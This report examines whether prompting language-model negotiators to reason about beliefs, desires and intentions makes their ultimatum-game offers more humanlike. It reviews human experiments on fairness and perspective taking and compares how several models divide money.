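# Does theory-of-mind reasoning make language-model negotiators follow human norms more closely?

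## The ultimatum game, theory of mind and what counts as a human norm

A language-model negotiator is a program, built on a large language model such as GPT-4o, that makes and answers offers in writing. Some researchers use such programs as stand-ins for human subjects in simulations of social life, and others hope to build agents that bargain on a person's behalf. Both groups have reason to care whether the programs bargain roughly as people do. One proposed way to make their bargaining more humanlike is to have the program write down, before each move, what it or the other player believes, wants and intends. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 2,700 simulated plays of the ultimatum game, a two-player bargaining exercise from experimental economics. They reported gains in agreement with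 human norms, consistency of decisions and negotiation outcomes. The phrase "human norms" needs the most care because people do not all play this game the same way.

### The game and the selfish prediction

In the classic ultimatum game, two anonymous players have $10 to divide. The proposer names a split, for instance $7 for herself and $3 for the other player. The responder then ends the game by accepting or rejecting it. If he accepts, both get what the proposer named. If he rejects, both get nothing.

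Suppose both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other. A responder offered one cent chooses between a cent and nothing, so he takes the cent. The proposer can predict this, so she offers one cent and keeps $9.99. Game theorists call reasoning from the last move back to the first "backward induction".

Güth and Kocher (2013) formalize the game in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. The proposer picks nonnegative shares x and y that add up to the pie p. The responder picks δ, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the payoffs are δx and δy. Backward induction leaves the responder with at most the smallest unit of money. The game also has many other equilibria, in the weaker sense that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose the responder's rule is to accept $5 or more and refuse anything less. The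 proposer's best reply is to offer exactly $5, and once she does, the responder gains nothing by dropping his rule. Any split of the $10 can be an equilibrium for the same reason. Theorists discard all but the most lopsided splits because such a rule contains an empty threat, since a responder who cares only about money would not refuse $4 once it was offered. The prediction depends on ruling out such threats, which is why Güth and Kocher think refusals are a bigger problem for the theory than equal offers are.

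### How people play

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first ultimatum game experiment, in which players divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report that seven of the 21 proposers offered half and that the mean offer was 37%. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When the players returned a week later, the mean offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered an equal split, and responders refused five of the 21 offers.

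Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. The median pie, or sum to be divided, was $10, the same amount that Yadav and colleagues later gave their models. Larger pies reduced the offered share only slightly, by less than six percentage points between the smallest pie and the largest, which was more than a sixth of a year's income per head. Responders refused less often as the pie grew, but one extra percentage point in their share had the same effect on refusals as a pie 48% larger.

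Results are even more consistent among university students, who make up most of the human data. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* that students most often offer half the stake, offer 40% to 45% on average, and refuse offers of 20% about half the time. This report bases what it calls the fairness norm on these figures. Under that norm, splits should be nearly equal, and a responder may refuse a very unequal one.

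A proposer may offer near half because she is fair-minded or because she expects a lower offer to be refused. If responders nearly always accept $5 and accept $2 only half the time, offering $5 earns her about $5 and offering $2 earns her $4 on average (half of $8). Güth and Kocher note that, given how people actually respond, the offer that earns the proposer most is either the equal split or around 40%. A selfish proposer who predicts responses well will therefore offer about as much as a fair-minded one. The dictator game partly separates the two motives, because the second player cannot refuse. The most common student offer in that game is zero and the mean usually falls between 20% and 30%, so a good part of the generosity, but not all of it, disappears without the threat of refusal.

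Proposers in the ultimatum game need theory of mind to predict whether the responder will refuse an offer. Henrich and colleagues mention a finding by Hill and Sally that about a third of autistic children and adults offered nothing in the game. Henrich and colleagues presume that these players could not imagine how the responder would react, and so behaved as the selfish model predicts. This explanation is a guess, and the same guess motivates prompting language models to think about the other player, in the expectation that they will make more humanlike offers.

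Henrich and colleagues' experiments make it harder to define a typical human offer. They ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with 564 pairs of players and stakes of at least a day's wages. No society had a majority of proposers who offered the minimum, but mean offers ranged from about 25% of the stake among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% in Lamalera, a coastal community in Indonesia. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon most often offered 15%, and their responders refused only one offer, although more than three quarters of the offers were below 30%. Tsimane responders in Bolivia refused none of their 70 offers. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders refused offers above 50% nearly as often as offers below 50%. Offers tended to be higher in groups that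 traded more in markets and in groups whose daily work rewarded cooperation more.

Oosterbeek and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in offers between world regions, only in refusals. Their regions were very broad (one ran from Chile to Honduras), so both results can be true. The student norm also depends on where the money comes from. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which Güth and Tietz auctioned off the two roles. The proposer's role sold for about twice as much as the responder's, equal splits nearly vanished, and offers settled around a third. So the near-equal split is mainly a norm for windfall money among students in market societies. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge the cultural part of this limitation, noting that the literature behind their norms comes predominantly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations.

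They also changed the rules so that the proposer can make a new offer after a rejection, for up to five rounds. The players get nothing only if the fifth round ends without a deal. Under backward induction the proposer still gets nearly everything, because the fifth round is an ordinary ultimatum game and the amount to be split does not shrink between rounds. But a responder who refuses in round one loses only time, whereas in the classic game he would lose the whole offer. The human refusal rates above come from the classic game.

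### Theory of mind and its orders

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself or others and use them to explain or predict behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 paper in which the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this capacity. Researchers who work on machines usually sort mental states into beliefs, desires and intentions, a scheme that computer scientists had used since the 1990s to design software agents. Beliefs are what an agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants, and intentions are what it plans to do. A proposer in the $10 game might believe that the responder will refuse less than $3, want to keep as much as possible, and intend to open at $2 and raise the offer slowly. *NegotiationToM* (Chan and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can track such states in human negotiations, includes an example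 of a negotiator who believes he knows nothing about which items the other side prefers and therefore intends to ask.

Theory of mind is divided into orders, and the terms can be confusing. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) uses the numbering common in research on negotiating agents. A zero-order agent observes what others do and learns from experience which actions work, without modeling minds. A first-order agent reasons about what the other player believes and wants. A second-order agent also reasons about how the other player reasons about minds, including its own. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, by the same researchers, gives an everyday example: he thinks that I don't know that the anonymous letter came from him.

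Yadav and colleagues use "zero-order" and "first-order" differently. Their zero-order prompt has the model answer three questions about its own beliefs, desires and intentions, which they describe as introspection. Their first-order prompt has it answer the same questions about the other player, and the combined prompt includes all six.

| Label | Agents of de Weerd and colleagues | Prompts of Yadav and colleagues |
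|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Learns from behaviour only ("offers of $3 have failed before") | Describe your own beliefs, desires and intentions |
| First-order | Models the other's mind ("she wants at least $4") | Describe the other player's beliefs, desires and intentions |
| Second-order | Models the other's view of minds ("she thinks I am desperate for a deal") | No such prompt |
| Combined | No such category | Describe both players' beliefs, desires and intentions |

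Readers who apply the older numbering to the language-model experiment will misread two of its prompts. In the zero-order prompt, the model has to put its own goals into words, so this is not a control condition without any mind-reading. The controls are the no-reasoning baseline, in which the model decides straight away, and the step-by-step prompt. The combined prompt is two lists of questions side by side, not a higher order of reasoning, since none of its six questions is about what the other player thinks about the model.

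A model may use second-order reasoning without being prompted to. In one transcript that Yadav and colleagues print, Llama 3.3, playing a responder under the first-order prompt, wrote that the proposer might believe the responder was desperate to get some money, which is second-order reasoning. The labels therefore describe the instruction, and the reasoning that follows may be of a higher or lower order.

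The zero-order prompt may also remind agents of their assigned roles. The instructions in this experiment define greedy, fair and selfless people and assign each agent one of these dispositions. An agent that must then state its own beliefs and desires will very likely paraphrase the one it was assigned. If its offers then fit the role more closely, the reminder may explain the change without any better understanding of the other player.

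### Four things "better aligned" can mean

When a researcher reports that a prompt made a negotiator "more aligned with human norms", or simply better, the result behind the words may be any of these:

- Splits are closer to equal, and responders refuse very unequal offers, as students do.
- Splits are closer to what the researchers expect from a person with the assigned disposition.
- Decisions fit the reasoning that the model wrote down beforehand, whatever the split.
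- Deals are better, in that more games end in agreement, agreement comes sooner, or one side earns more. (With a fixed $10 to divide, both sides can gain only if the alternative is no deal.)

Yadav and colleagues mostly use "human norms" to mean how well an agent's behavior fits its assigned disposition. They expect a greedy proposer to open by claiming at least 70% of the money, a fair one 50%, and a selfless one 30% or less. They expect responders, who have less control over the split, to accept a share of at least 60% if greedy, 50% if fair, and at most 40% if selfless. The deviation score is the difference in dollars between the share the agent claimed or accepted and the nearest edge of the expected range.

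These disposition norms are less firmly based on human data than their name implies. Yadav and colleagues call them heuristic. They note that economists have seldom studied truly selfless play, which they define as the opposite of greedy play. The average person also fits none of the three norms. A proposer who offers 40%, the mean in the meta-analysis, keeps $6 of the $10. That is $1 too much for a fair agent, $1 too little for a greedy one and $3 too much for a selfless one. A language model that played exactly like the average person would therefore get an imperfect score in every role.

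A small follow-up that Yadav and colleagues ran on newer models shows how badly the measures can conflict. In one condition, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 played a greedy proposer against a fair responder, ten times without reasoning and ten times with the combined prompt. Every game ended in the fifth and last round with $5 for each player.

The even split is a perfect result by the fairness norm. It should fail the disposition norm, because a greedy proposer should keep at least $7 and this one kept $5. Yet its deviation score was 0.0, because Yadav and colleagues score proposers only on the opening offer, and the openings were as greedy as required. The negotiation result is mixed, since all the games ended in agreement but used every available round, and the proposer earned far less than the roughly $9 that the same model got from selfless responders, who took the first offer. Whether the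 decisions matched the reasoning is a separate question. It can't be checked in the no-reasoning games, which had no written reasoning, and with the combined prompt a model could write "half is better than nothing", offer $5, and be entirely consistent.

An entirely selfish proposer could also offer an equal split. If she has seen a fair-minded responder repeatedly refuse lopsided offers, and knows this is the last round, she should offer $5 because she expects to get nothing otherwise. Better theory of mind would then bring her closer to an equal split and a higher payoff, but further from the 70% that the disposition norm prescribes. Yadav and colleagues set that norm without regard to who the responder is, a simplification they list among the study's limits.

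## Theory and human experiments on perspective taking and fairness

Better theory of mind need not make a proposer's offers fairer. Even if she can predict the responder's behavior perfectly, how she uses that prediction depends on what she wants and who the responder is.

### A selfish proposer who predicts well

Suppose a proposer cares only about her own money, can offer any whole number of dollars from $1 to $5 out of $10, and knows how often responders accept each offer.

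| Offer | Chance that he accepts | What she then keeps | What she earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.2 | $9 | $1.80 |
| $2 | 0.4 | $8 | $3.20 |
| $3 | 0.7 | $7 | $4.90 |
| $4 | 0.9 | $6 | $5.40 |
| $5 | 1.0 | $5 | $5.00 |

A proposer splitting $10 with a responder who rejects anything under $4 does best by offering $4, about what people offer on average. If the responder accepts anything, she does best by offering $1 and keeping $9, even though her motives and her skill at prediction are the same.

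She can also misjudge responders in either direction. If she wrongly believes that the responders in the table will accept any offer, she offers $1 and earns $1.80 on average, a third of what she could have earned. If she offers $4 to someone who would have accepted $1, she gives up $3 unnecessarily. Correcting either mistake raises her earnings, but correcting the first makes her look fairer and correcting the second makes her look greedier. Accurate prediction brings her closer to the fairness norm only when the responder is willing to refuse a low offer.

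### A proposer who dislikes inequality

A proposer might also offer half because she doesn't like having more than the other player. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), put this motive into a utility function, a formula for how much a player values an outcome. For two players it reads:

U = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

Here "own" and "other" are the two players' payoffs. The number α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and nobody would throw away her own money just to reduce a lead.

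The lowest share of the sum that a responder will accept is α/(1 + 2α). Let the whole sum be 1 and the responder's share be s, with s no more than one half. If he accepts, he gets s and the proposer gets 1 − s, so he is behind by 1 − 2s. His utility is then s − α(1 − 2s), which equals (1 + 2α)s − α. If he refuses, both get nothing and his utility is 0. He therefore accepts when (1 + 2α)s − α is at least 0, and solving for s gives the minimum share.

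A responder with α = 0 accepts any offer. The minimum acceptable share is a quarter when α = 0.5, a third when α = 1, and two fifths when α = 2, and it stays below one half however large α becomes. Under the selfish theory, a threat to refuse $2 is empty, but a responder with α = 1 would rather both players get nothing than accept $2 while the proposer keeps $8. Because β is below 1, the model predicts that responders never refuse offers above half, yet the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused such offers.

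The acceptance rates in the table could come from a population of such responders. Solving the formula for α gives α = s/(1 − 2s). If 20% of responders have an α of at most 0.125, 40% at most 1/3, 70% at most 0.75 and 90% at most 2, they will accept offers at the rates shown. The selfish proposer's $4 offer therefore depends on the responders' preference for fairness.

For the proposer, β matters more. Each dollar she gives away costs her a dollar and narrows her lead by two, so giving is worthwhile for its own sake if β is above one half. She then offers half to everybody, which doesn't require theory of mind. If β is below one half and she knows the responder's α, she offers the least he will accept. Estimating α requires theory of mind, so a prompt to think about the responder should mainly affect proposers with β below one half.

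It is hard to tell from a single offer which of the two motives is behind it. In the table, a proposer with β = 0.25 prefers a certain $5 to a 90% chance of $6 because she slightly dislikes getting more than the responder, so she offers half and looks fair. With a responder who accepts anything, she offers only $1. To learn why she offered half, an experimenter has to change the responder or remove the responder's power to refuse, as the dictator game does.

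Changing the rules of a game can entirely hide a preference for fairness. When several proposers compete for one responder, the model predicts that the responder gets the whole sum, even if the proposers dislike inequality, because a proposer who offers less loses the deal to someone else. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that the economic environment determines whether fair or selfish types dominate behaviour.

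### Children who pass and fail a false-belief test

Preschoolers are useful for studying the link because some have not yet fully acquired theory of mind. In the usual test, a child watches a story in which a girl puts a ball in a chest and leaves, and a boy moves the ball while she is away. The experimenter asks where the girl will look for it. A child who understands that the girl has a false belief points to the chest, and a child who doesn't points to where the ball is now.

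Takagishi, Kameshima and colleagues (2010), in *Theory of Mind Enhances Preference for Fairness*, gave the false-belief test to 68 Japanese preschoolers, aged about five and a half on average, who also played the ultimatum game in pairs. The proposer divided ten candies between the two halves of a tray. The responder could accept by lifting the tray, which gave each child their share, or reject by pushing a lever that dropped all the candies into a black box. The 23 proposers who passed the test offered 4.70 candies on average, and the 11 who failed offered 2.64. Of those who passed, 83% offered at least half, compared with 36% of those who failed.

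Age does not seem to explain the difference. When the researchers entered age and the test result into one regression, the test result predicted offers and age did not. Adding the children's sex and their teachers' ratings of how well each pair got on did not change this. But researchers cannot randomly assign theory of mind to children, so other differences between the children could explain the result. The researchers did not measure language or general reasoning, and children who are ahead in those may both pass the test and understand the game better. The comparison also depends on only 11 children who failed the test.

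The title refers to a preference for fairness, but the experiment can't distinguish this from prudence. Responders refused six of the 11 offers below five candies and none of the 23 offers of five or more. At that rate, a proposer who tried to keep nine candies would end up with about four on average, fewer than the five she could have for certain. So a greedy child with good foresight would also have offered half. A low offer doesn't show that a proposer lacks foresight, either. Takagishi and colleagues connect the limits of chimpanzees' theory of mind to an experiment by Jensen, Call and Tomasello, in which chimpanzees made unfair offers and other chimpanzees accepted them. But a proposer who understood such responders perfectly would also have offered very little.

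To check whether the children foresaw anger, the researchers asked 34 other children how a classmate would feel if the child got eight candies and the classmate got two. Ten of the 12 who passed the false-belief test (83%) pointed to an angry face, as did 15 of the 22 who failed (68%). The researchers tested each group against chance but did not compare the two groups with each other. With groups this small, the difference is weak evidence that only the children who passed could foresee the anger.

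A larger study supports the strategic reading somewhat better. Takagishi, Koizumi and colleagues (2014) had 146 preschoolers play the game and take both a false-belief test and a test of understanding other people's emotions. Children who did better on the false-belief test offered more as proposers and refused less often as responders. Their understanding of emotions predicted neither behaviour. If the fairness norm includes refusing very unequal offers, children with better theory of mind followed it more closely as proposers but less closely as responders. Children who failed the false-belief test still refused unfair offers, so disliking a bad deal apparently does not require much insight into the person who proposed it.

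Results for older children are less consistent. Castelli, Massaro and colleagues (2010) had 177 children aged five to ten play repeated rounds with either another child or a roulette wheel. A wheel has no intentions, so a child who refuses its offers must be objecting to the split itself. Sensitivity to fairness mattered at every age, while the relevance of theory of mind differed between children whose decisions were stable and those whose decisions changed. In *What is fair for you?* (2014), Castelli and colleagues found that theory of mind was unrelated to the children's concept of fairness but played a part in their strategic behaviour, inclining them to accept more equal divisions and to reject offers of more than half. Castelli and colleagues' *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game*, from the same year, found no influence of theory of mind on the decisions of children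 aged eight to ten. *Merit overrules theory of mind when young children share resources with others* (2020) also reports no detectable effect of false-belief understanding on sharing, although the children shared more with a co-worker who had earned it.

In *Theory-of-mind Ability and Cooperation*, Ridinger and McBride (2017) studied adults playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, the players choose at the same time. In the other, the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. Ridinger and McBride predicted that people with high theory-of-mind ability would respond more to the change from simultaneous to sequential play, both in how much cooperation they expected and in how much they cooperated, and their experiment supported the prediction. Ability affected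 cooperation through beliefs about what others would do, which is again the strategic route, and a player who correctly expected defection would have no such reason to cooperate.

### Adults told to take the other side's perspective

Researchers can't assign people a level of theory-of-mind ability, but they can instruct them to think about the other side, which is the closest human equivalent of a theory-of-mind prompt. Such experiments can show the effects of the instruction, whether or not it changes anyone's underlying ability.

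In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) found that considering other group members' thoughts led people to say that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then to take a larger one.

Epley's *Be Mindwise* (2014) describes one experiment in which groups of four played fishing interests that were depleting the North Atlantic cod. Everyone saw how many fish had to stay in the sea, how many each party could catch, and what else each party could fish for if the cod ran out. After a 25-minute conference, each participant reported how much they would catch the following year. Participants in the perspective-taking condition first considered how much each of the others would think it fair to catch. This increased distrust and selfishness, and the perspective-taking groups collapsed their fishery fastest. The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker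 Side of Perspective Taking* describes a similar result from a cookie-baking contest, in which participants who thought about what was fair for others said they should have fewer of the good chocolate chips but then took more.

Epley and colleagues call this reactive egoism. People who consider a rival's perspective expect selfishness, so they act selfishly to protect themselves. The effect was weaker in cooperative settings. Epley adds that fishermen believe one another to be more selfish than they are, so the instruction made people act on a mistaken view of their partners. Nobody in the fishing game could veto a large catch. In the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject the offer, a low opinion of the responder could raise or lower the offer. A proposer should offer less if he expects the responder to accept any amount of money, but more if he expects the responder to be spiteful.

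Two other papers suggest the same. *From Glue to Gasoline* describes perspective taking as an amplifier that supports generous impulses in cooperative settings but leads people in competitive settings to behave unethically to avoid being exploited first. *Imagine-Self Perspective-Taking and Rational Self-Interested Behavior in a Simple Experimental Normal-Form Game* (2017) compared 195 players who were told to imagine themselves in the other's position with 209 who were not. The instructed players reached more of the outcomes that rational, self-interested players would reach.

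A larger and more recent pair of experiments found the opposite. Cantiani, van Beest and Erle (2025), in *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation*, recruited 1,446 people to play haulage companies in groups of three. The companies had 4, 3 and 2 tons of freight, and any coalition with at least 5 tons could claim and divide a bonus of 9,000 euros. The company with 4 tons seems the strongest, but the other two often exclude it because they expect it to demand too much. Cantiani and colleagues gave this player a written "performance tip", either to consider the others' perspectives or to focus on their own, and had them write a short essay about it before bargaining. Because the players had to put the perspective into words, this procedure is unusually similar to prompting a language model.

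In the first experiment, players given the perspective-taking tip first asked for 4,778 euros for themselves, compared with 5,176 for those given the self-focused tip. The gap was almost the same in the second experiment, at 4,756 against 5,126. Perspective takers also proposed a coalition of all three companies more often, although this difference was borderline in the second experiment. They saw the game as less competitive and were less set on maximizing their own earnings, the opposite of reactive egoism.

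Players given the perspective-taking tip got into the winning coalition about as often as the self-focused players, and their final payoffs did not differ significantly in either experiment. The tip's effect seemed to fade in later rounds. So perspective taking made opening offers more generous without improving results, and measuring only the opening offers would not have shown this. Cantiani and colleagues had no group without a tip, so the difference in opening offers might come partly from the self-focused tip making people greedier.

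After the negotiation, players reported how much perspective taking they had done during the game. Those who reported little did worse with the perspective-taking tip than with the self-focused one, while those who reported a lot did about equally well with either. This doesn't establish that the tip harms people who are bad at taking perspectives, because the analysis was exploratory and the players already knew how the negotiation had gone when they answered.

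To explain why the fishing and haulage experiments disagreed, Cantiani and colleagues suggest that their own game emphasizes a shared goal, since nobody earns anything without a coalition. In the ultimatum game, both players also need a deal, but every dollar one gains is a dollar the other loses, so neither experiment's result necessarily applies to it.

### Negotiations in which both sides can gain

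The benefits of perspective taking are clearest when two negotiators can find something to trade. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) studied MBA students on negotiation courses. They compared perspective taking, which means working out the other person's thoughts, with empathy, which means connecting with the other person's feelings.

In the first study, pairs of students negotiated the sale of a gas station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller needed work after a planned sailing trip and the buyer needed managers, so the two could agree on a lower price plus a job. Of the 35 pairs, 24 reached such a deal. Pairs who scored higher on a perspective-taking questionnaire did so more often, but pairs who scored higher on empathy did not. This evidence is correlational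 and rather thin (p = .050), and the students filled in the questionnaire a week after negotiating.

In the second study, 76 new pairs played the same game, and the researchers varied the buyer's instructions. Pairs reached a deal 39% of the time when buyers simply focused on their own role, 54% when buyers tried to understand the seller's feelings, and 76% when they tried to understand the seller's thoughts and interests. Only the difference between 39% and 76% was statistically significant. Sellers, however, were happiest with how they were treated by buyers who tried to understand their feelings.

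The third study can show who gets the gains. A recruiter and a job candidate negotiated eight issues, four of which mattered more to one side than to the other. For example, the bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, while vacation time was worth up to 1,600 to the candidate and 4,000 to the recruiter. If points rose in even steps, meeting halfway on both issues would give each side 2,800. If each gave way on the issue they cared less about, each would get 4,000. The researchers randomly gave each recruiter one of three instructions.

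| Recruiter's instruction | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Joint points | Pairs reaching the maximum of 13,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Imagine how the candidate feels | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Understand what the candidate thinks | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

Recruiters told to think about the candidate's thoughts earned more than those told to consider their own role, and so did the candidates they faced. The recruiter's share of the joint points hardly changed, at 51% with the perspective-taking instruction and 50% with the self-focused one. With the empathy instruction, it fell to 43%. Compared with the self-focused condition, the candidates' gain under the empathy instruction was statistically significant, but the recruiters' loss was not. Small changes in the wording of an instruction to consider the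 other side can apparently affect who benefits from it.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the instruction caused better deals, but not that perspective taking makes people fairer. The perspective takers had more points to divide, but divided them much as the self-focused recruiters did. A $10 ultimatum game has no hidden job offer to discover, or concession that one side would readily make, so perspective taking couldn't produce most of this benefit there. The comparison group considered their own role, so they were closer to a language model with the zero-order prompt, which has it describe its own mental states, than to one with no prompt.

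### Thinking about a mind and being right about it

The strategic argument requires the proposer's predictions to be accurate, and instructions to take someone's perspective do not seem to improve accuracy. Epley describes an experiment with 104 couples in which one partner predicted the other's answers to twenty questions about attitudes, such as whether they like to pay cash. Without special instructions, predictions correlated with the true answers at .5 and missed by an average of 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Partners who first wrote about a typical day in the other's life and then tried to put themselves in the other's shoes did slightly worse, with a correlation of .39 and an average error of 1.7, and were the most overconfident group. Letting a third group talk through the questions with their partner beforehand cut the error nearly in half.

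In *Perspective mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) report 25 experiments on whether instructing people to adopt another person's perspective helps them judge that person's mind more accurately. They conclude that understanding someone else's mind requires getting their perspective, for example by asking them, rather than imagining it. This fits the gas-station negotiation, where the buyers had 50 minutes to ask the seller questions. In an ultimatum game without conversation, the proposer can learn about the responder only from his refusals, and in the classic one-round game she makes her only offer before she could see one.

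### What higher orders of reasoning add

Researchers cannot be sure how far people follow an instruction to take another's perspective, but in a simulation the programmer sets how deeply each agent reasons. De Weerd and colleagues had software agents play Colored Trails, a game in which players trade the colored chips they need to cross a board of colored squares. The agents alternate offers, and neither knows at the start which square the other is trying to reach. First-order theory of mind was of limited use, but second-order theory of mind helped a great deal, because an agent that considers how the other side will interpret its offers can use them to communicate its own interests. If an agent asks for blue chips and gives up red ones, for instance, a perceptive partner will realize that the agent's path runs over blue squares.

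In a later study, de Weerd and colleagues (2022) varied how much the negotiating environment changed over time. When more of its features changed, agents without theory of mind had more trouble predicting what others would do, and agents with theory of mind scored higher. An ultimatum game over the same $10 is very stable, which is a reason to expect theory of mind to help less there.

The simulated agents differ only in their order of reasoning, so the simulations support a causal claim that the studies of children can't. But the agents are built to raise their own scores, so any benefit they get is strategic. They also reason as programmed, while a person or a language model told to reason the same way may do it badly. How deeply people reason about a partner also depends partly on the partner. De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015) found in *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of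 second-order theory of mind* that people who negotiate with a sophisticated software partner may start to use second-order reasoning themselves.

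## How language models divide money without theory-of-mind prompts

Without theory-of-mind prompts, some models offer much less than people do and others offer much more. A prompt that raised or lowered every offer would therefore move some models closer to the fairness norm and others further from it.

### Six models in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave six models a one-round ultimatum game without assigning them any character. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. Sometimes the model played for itself, and sometimes it advised a human principal, the person it was bargaining for. The prompt described the other player as a person or as another AI model, but nobody answered the offers. Araujo and Uhlig repeated each question at least 50 times, starting afresh each time. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept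 as a responder.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The six average offers have a mean of 39.7%, almost exactly the 40% that people offer, but only Llama 3.3's average is within five points of the human figure. Its average is that close only because high and low offers offset each other. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20% when it advised a person.

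Four of the models offered smaller shares when the sum was larger. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the average offer by about 13 percentage points for Llama 3.2, 9 for Llama 3.3, and 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. It raised Gemma's offers by 6 points and left GPT-5 mini's unchanged. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people's offers fall only slightly as the stakes rise.

DeepSeek's offers depended heavily on the responder. In Araujo and Uhlig's most detailed regression, its estimated offers were about half whenever the responder was human, whatever the sum. When DeepSeek advised a person who was facing an AI, it recommended offering about 10%. When it played for itself against an AI, its offer fell from 54% when the sum was $10 to about 6% when the sum was $10,000. A proposer who expected people to refuse low offers and machines to accept them might well behave like this, so DeepSeek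 may already distinguish between responders without a theory-of-mind prompt. Gemma, however, offered people an average of 24 points less than it offered machines.

Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the proposers forgo. They subtracted the responder's assumed minimum from the whole sum to get the most the proposer could have kept, then calculated how much of this maximum the proposer gave up with the actual offer. A proposer who offers less than the minimum gives up all of it. Araujo and Uhlig assumed a minimum of 25% for human responders. For AI responders, they used the minimum that the same model had named for itself.

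All the models gave up money by offering either too much or too little. Llama 3.3, playing for itself against an AI, gave up 96% of the attainable payoff because it offered nearly everything. When DeepSeek advised a person playing against an AI, the loss was 100%, because the 10% offers it recommended were lower than it would have accepted itself. With a human responder, DeepSeek's advice led to a loss of about 31%.

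That last figure is probably too high. If people accept any offer of at least 25%, a proposer who offers half keeps $5 when she could have kept $7.50, a loss of a third. But the offer that earns the proposer most from people is between 40% and half, so an equal split with a person costs her much less than Araujo and Uhlig's method implies. Offers of 60% or 90% are harder to justify this way.

### When a smaller offer is more humanlike

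If a prompt lowered Llama 3.2's average offer from 68% to 50%, the model would score lower on generosity but follow human norms more closely. Its average offer would be 10 points from the human average instead of 28, and would match the split that students most often propose. For GPT-5 mini, a higher average offer would be an improvement.

An average over several models can hide such changes. If a prompt moved all six models in the table to 40%, the human figure, their mean offer would rise by only 0.3 points, but their average distance from that figure would fall from about 18 points to zero. To find out whether a prompt makes models more humanlike, a researcher has to measure each model's distance from the norm with and without the prompt.

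The models' written rationales suggest why some offers are so high. In many of them, the model treats refusal as the main danger and recommends a larger offer to avoid it. In one case Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI responder. People nearly always accept half, so offering another $4 would do almost nothing to prevent a human from refusing, and there is little reason to think a machine would demand it. If the rationale is accurate, Mistral has a bad partner model (its estimate of what the other side will accept), and a first-order prompt might correct that estimate and so lower the offer. A zero-order prompt might lower the offer too, simply by having the model write down that it wants money. Araujo and Uhlig caution, though, that a rationale does not reliably show what produced the offer.

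They suspect that the generosity comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, but they did not test versions of the models from before that stage. Every model except DeepSeek was a version tuned to follow instructions. Such tuning evidently doesn't make every model generous, since GPT-5 mini offered 7.5%.

Comparing offers in the ultimatum game with those in the dictator game is a better test of whether fear of refusal drives them. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that only five of ten leading models offered more, as people do, when the other player could refuse. Four of the models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the stakes. A prompt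 to think about the responder could add a consideration that five of the models ignored, but it could also make their offers larger.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the money, which is already the human range and leaves little room for improvement. OpenAI's newest models in the study offered less.

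These results also come from different baselines. Araujo and Uhlig's answer template put the rationale before the amounts, so their models reasoned briefly in writing before they decided. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the models had to answer with only a whole number, which is much closer to a no-reasoning baseline. A theory-of-mind prompt may appear to have a larger effect when compared with number-only answers than with ordinary written reasoning.

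### The right average with the wrong pattern

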